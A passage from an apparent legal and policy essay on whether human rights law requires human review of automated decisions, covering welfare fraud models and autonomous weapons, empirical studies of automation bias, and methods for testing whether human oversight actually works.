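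Huq's alternative has a serious weakness for claimants. Suppose the model stops 300 payments a night and is right about 294 of them, a better record than any caseworker's. The six honest people who lose their rent money have no complaint under the right Huq proposes, because the decisions were well calibrated. They need a person or a system to correct their individual cases. Huq himself recounts how an automated background check wrongly disqualified Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, from housing assistance. The mistake came to light only because one conscientious person looked into it.

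That story supports a right to have errors corrected, but not necessarily by a person, since another program might have found the mistake. Solove and Matsumi (2024) offer a reason to insist on a person, arguing that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. Automated systems give more weight to what can be counted, which can change the nature of the decision. For example, a fraud model may include the number of appointments someone missed but have no field to record that their parent was dying.

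Solove and Matsumi also observe that people often perform badly when they review an algorithm's output. Their argument therefore supports letting a person decide from the start more than it supports adding a reviewer at the end. The argument is also weaker than in 2024, because current models can read a claimant's letter about a dying parent and take it into account.

Huq's position has also become dated. He excluded decisions with a moral element from automation because the machine learning of 2020 mainly predicted outcomes from past data. AI systems can now discuss competing values and apply vague rules, so this limit no longer clearly separates moral decisions from others. The case for keeping moral decisions with people now has to rest more on dignity or democratic legitimacy and less on what machines cannot do. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) raises the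 possibility that the public will eventually demand decisions by AI. If that happened, a right based only on today's preferences would lose its basis.

### Decisions to kill

The case for a human decision is strongest when a machine might choose whom to kill. Human control is useful only beforehand, because nobody can appeal after a fatal mistake, whereas an agency can repay a benefit it wrongly stopped. Even Huq allows that there might be an obligation to keep a human in the loop for armed drones, provided that human involvement does not seriously damage the war effort. He reasons that full automation would make killing cheaper and could lead to much more of it.

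Dignity also seems to matter more here, though it does not always depend on who decides. In 2006 the German Constitutional Court struck down a law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked plane, because the state would have treated the innocent people on board as mere objects. A human minister would have given the order, so some killings are wrong whoever decides on them. Opponents of autonomous weapons therefore have to explain what further wrong is done when a machine decides. They usually answer that a machine cannot understand what a life is worth or decide to show mercy.

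The UN Human Rights Committee addressed autonomous weapons in paragraph 65 of its General Comment No. 36 (2018), on the right to life. It wrote that states "must always consider" how new weapons affect that right. It found that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult legal and ethical questions, including about responsibility, and concluded that states "should not" develop and use them "unless it has been established" that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law.

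This is a presumption against autonomous weapons, but not a rule that a person must approve every attack. A state could try to rebut it by showing that its weapon reliably complies with the law. Like other general comments, this one does not bind states.

States themselves came closer to a duty in 2019, when the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers, endorsed eleven guiding principles on autonomous weapons by consensus. One is that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons "must be retained". The principles are not binding, and a commander can be responsible for a weapon that selects its own targets. American policy similarly requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which might not include a human decision about each target.

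The Convention's parties met in Geneva in November 2026 for a review conference. They had a text that could have been the basis for a future instrument (Travers, 2026, *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*). Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a legally binding instrument.

The UN arms conference did not agree to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties decided instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose content and legal status remain open. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also attributes this outcome to American and Russian opposition. The instrument could still become a binding protocol, but any party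 can block it under the consensus rule.

Support from 98 states is substantial, and no comparable group has demanded a treaty on human decisions about welfare or credit. That support does not prove a customary rule, however. States that ask for a new treaty may believe the rule is not yet law, much as the word "new" counts against treating Shany's right as existing law. The International Law Commission also gives weight to whether the states most involved in an activity take part in the practice, and Russia and the United States are among the leading military powers.

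Existing law still limits autonomous weapons. Armed forces must distinguish civilians from fighters, and they may not launch an attack expected to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. If a weapon cannot meet these rules without human judgement, using it without that judgement is already illegal. As with Amoroso's argument, the duty to involve a person then depends on what the machine can do, and a government with a more capable weapon will claim that the duty no longer applies.

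A treaty could make human control mandatory regardless of how good the weapons become. Its supporters could conclude one among themselves without Russia's consent. Governments did this for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, after talks under the same Convention had disappointed them. Russia and the United States joined neither treaty.

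## What the evidence on human reviewers means for the duty

A treaty or statute can require human review for any reason its drafters choose, and the requirement stays binding even if the reviewers do it badly. A duty that courts infer from existing rights is easier to challenge, because the state must protect the right and review is only a means of doing so. Amoroso's argument therefore depends on the premise that oversight reduces the risks of AI decisions. If a caseworker who opens the claimant's file would approve the cancellation anyway, the review takes ten minutes of the agency's time without protecting anyone. Psychologists and economists have tested this premise.

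### Professionals and a discriminatory system

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre that tested whether professionals correct a system that discriminates in hiring and lending. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed addition and play a game in which they could repay borrowed money or keep it. The researchers then trained models to predict from personal details who would be a productive worker or a reliable borrower. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score. The "generic" models also used gender and nationality, and they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

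Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between the applicants in 12 pairs. One group decided alone, another saw the fair system's recommendations, and a third saw the generic system's. The researchers told the third group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one, but they followed neither very closely. They picked the recommended applicant only about 55% of the time even when the system's grades clearly favoured that person. The advice still affected whom they chose. Professionals who worked without a system tended to prefer women. This preference disappeared with the fair system and became a preference for men with the discriminatory one.

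Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. The results are awkward for anyone who relies on oversight, because the professionals rejected so much advice that they earned no more than colleagues without AI, yet still let the system's bias into their decisions. Most would have earned more by always following the advice.

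However, nobody had asked the participants to prevent discrimination. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. In follow-up interviews, they saw their role as representing their employer and asked for clearer guidance on when to override a system. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that ordinary decision-makers will not correct discrimination on their own initiative, but weaker evidence about trained reviewers whose job is to look for it. The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it.

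### Automation bias and time pressure

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, gave 2,784 online workers a task closer to checking a benefits file. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports and had to decide whether the greenhouse gas figure an AI had supposedly extracted from each one was correct. The researchers had planted the errors, so they knew every right answer.

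How often people caught an error depended heavily on its type. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions. A caseworker might notice two identical wage entries as easily as these participants noticed a mistyped digit, but would probably catch closer to 31% of mistakes in how the agency applies a rule to irregular earnings.

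Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, and they rejected fewer figures than the other half. They missed more errors, but their overall accuracy did not suffer because they also left more correct figures alone. An agency that requires caseworkers to justify restoring a payment but not stopping one should expect them to restore fewer payments and miss more errors. A bonus for the most accurate participants made no clear difference. People who were sceptical of AI did better than people who liked it.

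Wrong AI advice can mislead experts too. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI made the experts more accurate on average. But in about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert who had been on the correct side of a clinically important threshold moved to the wrong side after seeing a wrong prediction. Because the assisted estimates include those where the AI was right, the experts were misled in more than 7% of the cases where it was wrong.

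The experts worked under a time limit on half the images. Under time pressure, these reversals were no more common, but the resulting errors were larger and the experts relied more on the AI. Those with more professional experience relied on it less. The study is small and covers one task, so a welfare agency cannot use it to determine how many minutes a file needs. But it suggests that a short deadline damages review even when the number of mistakes stays the same.

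Explaining the machine's reasoning doesn't reliably help reviewers catch its errors. The EDPS describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments, and their accuracy fell when a wrong recommendation came with an easily understood explanation. *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests*, in The Parliament Magazine, reports that people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations even after an explanation and several rounds of practice.

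According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the strength of automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and the reviewer's accountability. An employer controls much of this, so a state has little legal excuse for a failure it could have prevented by organising the work differently.

### Review that caught errors

Scholars had doubts about human oversight before most of these experiments. *Human Control over Automation* (Koulu, 2020) criticised EU policymakers for ignoring earlier research on the shortcomings of human oversight. In 2022 Ben Green argued that policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms generally fail to fix the algorithms' flaws. According to the summary of the critique in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), such policies also make controversial systems look legitimate and shield agencies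 and vendors from accountability.

Later research has been less uniformly negative. The best counterexample is *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025), a randomised trial in an American child protection agency with a sample of 4,681. At the agency, teams of about five social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a risk score from 1 to 20, based on past child welfare records. They did so in at least 73% of these decisions but were free to disagree with the score. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose scores were available to the teams, although the teams did not investigate more families overall.

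The teams did not simply investigate the families with the highest scores. Their discussion notes suggest that the tool let them consider things it did not measure, such as a recent change in a family's circumstances. The trial is good evidence that people and an algorithm can do better together than people alone. But the legal question is whether adding a person improves a decision that software would otherwise make alone, and the trial had no group in which the algorithm decided. Grimon and Mills simulated that comparison and concluded that the teams probably did better, but a simulation is weaker evidence than the trial.

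Michigan's unemployment insurance system allows a rough, real-world comparison of fraud findings made with and without staff involvement. A state review found that 93% of the findings the agency's computer made alone between October 2013 and August 2015 were wrong (Associated Press, 2017). Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other cases. By May 2017, the agency had re-examined 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5% of them (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017).

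The staff may not have caused the difference, because the two groups of cases could have differed from the start. Even if they did, an agency that wrongly accuses nearly half the people its employees help to judge is not protecting those people. But people can find such errors. A later review overturned thousands of findings, and 72% of the reversals involved quarterly wage information that the agency had originally averaged. Reviewers of European air passenger data likewise rejected most of the matches they checked.

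### The conditions for useful review

The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, relevant information, the freedom to override the system, and intentions that fit the role, such as wanting the outcome to be fair. Poland's public employment service formally met the first condition between 2014 and 2019, because its advisers could change the category that an algorithm assigned to a job seeker. But they had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

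The American social workers had only minutes for each decision, so time alone does not explain their success. They worked in teams, had information the model lacked and faced no pressure to agree with it. A welfare caseworker who sees only the wage records the model has already used has no such extra information. The caseworker could get it by phoning the employer or reading the claimant's explanation, but this takes longer than ten minutes.

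Training is most useful when it exposes reviewers to the system's failures. The EDPS cites research in which direct experience of such failures reduced automation bias. It also recommends that, where time permits, reviewers record their own judgement before they see the system's output.

### What review would do for 100,000 claims

Suppose the agency runs its model over 100,000 claims, of which 95,000 are in order and 5,000 involve a real overpayment. The model correctly flags 4,100 of the overpayments and wrongly flags 2% of the claims that are in order, or 1,900. Without review, the agency stops all 6,000 payments, including the 1,900 to people whose claims were in order.

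The table compares two kinds of review before the payment stops. All the numbers are assumptions, although the 20% and 80% detection rates are close to the worst and best that Beck and colleagues measured.

| | Quick review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|
| Time per flagged file | 10 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Wrong flags caught | 20% | 80% |
| Right flags wrongly cleared | 5% | 10% |
| Wrongful suspensions avoided | 380 | 1,520 |
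| Wrongful suspensions remaining | 1,520 | 380 |
| Real overpayments let through | 205 | 410 |
| Staff hours | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Careful review takes three times as many hours but prevents four times as many wrongful suspensions, so preventing each one takes about two hours instead of 2.6. The agency would need about two full-time caseworkers, each working 1,600 hours a year. That would be hard to call an impossible or disproportionate burden when it lets 1,520 people keep their rent money.

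The results assume that reviewers see every flagged file. An agency might save time by sending them only the files with uncertain scores, but *Beyond accuracy* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, warns that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. The claimant's file would probably get a very high score because of the duplicate wages, so it might never reach a caseworker.

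Review makes the decisions more accurate overall only if it clears more wrong flags than right ones. If reviewers clear a share *c* of the *F* wrong flags (the catch rate) and a share *w* of the *T* right flags (the wrongful clearance rate), the condition is *cF* > *wT*. Both kinds of review meet it here.

Now suppose a better model wrongly flags only 0.1% of valid claims, or 95 people, and still finds the same 4,100 overpayments. Careful review prevents 76 wrongful suspensions but lets 410 overpayments through, so it increases the total number of errors. The review takes about 2,100 hours, or nearly 28 hours for each wrongful suspension prevented.

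The agency could still have a good reason to pay for the review. A claimant who loses the rent money may lose a home, whereas an overpayment costs the state money that it can often recover. Leaving staff costs aside, review is worthwhile on these numbers if a wrongful suspension is at least 5.4 times as bad as a missed overpayment. Many people would accept that, but the case for review would then rest on a value judgement rather than on a claim that people decide more accurately.

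### Three grounds for a human reviewer

Amoroso's premise that nothing can replace human judgement is harder to defend now that the leading AI models of late 2026 can read a whole benefits file and apply the rules to it. No published study seems to compare these models with caseworkers on real benefit claims, so nobody can say which would make fewer mistakes. The experiments do not settle the question either, since the child protection tool, for example, used a form of logistic regression, a much older and simpler method.

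The premise now looks doubtful for tasks where all the relevant facts are already in the file. It is more plausible where someone has to gather facts in person, for instance by visiting a family's home. The argument for human oversight therefore depends on what the person is supposed to contribute.

If the reason is accuracy, it holds only as long as the person and the machine together make better decisions than the machine alone. This can be true even when the machine is more accurate than the reviewer, because the reviewer can still catch some of its mistakes. But the second version of the example shows how the reason eventually fails. The EDPS quotes the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who noticed in 1983 that employers install an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check that it is working. Chiodo and colleagues raise a similar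 worry about people who supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

A better reason may be that people and machines make different kinds of error. Suppose the model is wrong about 100 files in 10,000 and a caseworker, deciding independently, is wrong about 500. If their errors are unrelated, the caseworker will disagree with the model on 590 files, including 95 of the 100 it got wrong. Letting the caseworker overrule the model would raise errors from 100 to 500, but looking more closely at the files where they disagree could correct nearly all of the model's mistakes.

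This works only if the caseworker decides without seeing the score. In the pathology experiment, the AI's prediction influenced the final estimate almost as much as the expert's own earlier judgement did, so the two opinions were no longer independent. A second AI system built differently could also make different errors. The ground therefore still holds with a more accurate machine, at least for a while, but it supports getting a second opinion more than it supports having a human give it.

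The need for an answerable person does not depend on accuracy. Someone should be able to explain the decision to the claimant, listen to the reply, correct any mistake and take responsibility for the decision. Koulu finds that legal scholars often connect human agency with the legitimacy of legal decisions. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to fairness in the sense of accountability and empathy. Arguments from dignity also support having an answerable person.

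But accountability doesn't require a caseworker to open every file before the payment stops. It might be enough for a senior official to answer for the model and its threshold, and for a caseworker to be able to reverse decisions on appeal. A junior employee with ten minutes per file and no influence over the model would be a poor choice to hold accountable. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they could not control.

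### How to test whether oversight is effective

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the word "effectively" in Article 14 of the Act makes effectiveness the legal standard, so a provider cannot comply merely by warning reviewers about automation bias. The EDPS calls oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes, for example by preventing harm, though it does not offer a legal interpretation.

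*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) contrasts two ways of checking compliance. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to see whether there is a stop button and whether reviewers have been trained and told about automation bias. This takes little effort, but an agency could meet every item on the list while its reviewers miss four out of five wrong flags. In the second, an auditor watches reviewers at work and measures whether they detect bad outputs and override them correctly. This requires expertise in psychology, and the results may not carry over to another system or office.

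Airport security software already does something similar, inserting fictional threats into X-ray images at unpredictable moments and showing screeners immediately whether they found them. A welfare agency could mix 200 invented files into its caseworkers' queue, 100 flagged wrongly and 100 flagged correctly. If the caseworkers clear 31 of the wrong flags, their true detection rate is probably between 23% and 41%. The correctly flagged files are needed because a caseworker who cleared every flag would otherwise get a perfect score.

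Agreement rates are easier to collect but harder to interpret. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The officers could have been deferring to the system without thinking for themselves, or the system could usually have been right. In the first version of the welfare example, quick reviewers would uphold 90% of the flags and careful ones 68%. But if the model were nearly perfect, careful reviewers should also uphold almost all of them.

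Planted files work only if there is a right answer. Whether two branches of an employer reported the same wages is a matter of fact, but whether a decision is fair often isn't. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring system that invites four of ten men and three of ten women to an interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below the 80% minimum in a common rule of thumb. An overseer might still consider the selection fair, and a court applying EU discrimination law would not have to use that rule.

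Proving that automation bias affected a particular decision is harder still. Researchers normally need many decisions to detect a bias, so Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts who examine the working conditions and the records. Time stamps could be especially useful. If the log shows that the caseworker spent four seconds on the claimant's file, the claimant can argue that the review was inadequate with little need for psychological evidence.

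No regulator seems to have set a pass mark for human oversight, and Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards almost any arrangement could count as compliant. The EDPS also wants standard measures of how well oversight performs. Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, then an empirical test where the checklist gives no clear answer. This seems sensible for a small company, but a public agency that stops thousands of payments a year has enough cases and enough at stake to run the test from the start.

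### Whether weak evidence defeats the duty

A government could cite the experiments in its defence, arguing that human rights law cannot require the state to pay for reviewers who catch only a fifth of the wrong flags. The claimant has a good reply, because the European Court of Human Rights asks only whether a measure had a real prospect of changing the outcome. Even the quick review in the example keeps 380 people from losing their rent money.

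The government has a better argument if another safeguard works better than human review. Suppose half of the 1,900 wrong flags come from duplicate wage records. A program that removes the duplicates would prevent 950 wrongful suspensions, far more than quick review does, and would take almost no staff time. The evidence would then weaken the claim to a human reviewer but strengthen the claim that the agency must provide an effective safeguard.

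Where a court has made human review a condition of using a system, evidence that the review works poorly counts against using the system. The Court of Justice held that the suitability of passenger screening depends on the human check working properly. If the same reasoning applied to the welfare agency, proof that its caseworkers miss 80% of the wrong flags would threaten its use of the whole system, and hiring more caseworkers to do the same quick review would not solve the problem.

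A statutory duty also becomes stricter. The AI Act names automation bias, so an agency cannot treat it as an unforeseeable human weakness. Laux and Ruschemeier think the agency, not only the company that built the system, has to counter the bias as far as it controls the causes, which include workload and training. They also warn against overcorrecting, because reviewers who distrust every output will introduce errors of their own.

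Some systems will remain harmful however well the agency trains its reviewers. The EDPS says that human oversight cannot repair a fundamentally defective system, and proposes institutional checks such as public evaluation and approval before anyone uses the system. On this approach, the agency would have to show that its model and safeguards together protect claimants before it stopped any payments. That is much more demanding than requiring an official to sign off each decision. But an agency could also meet this standard by proving that its model did better without a reviewer, and the claimant would then need a different reason to demand human review.
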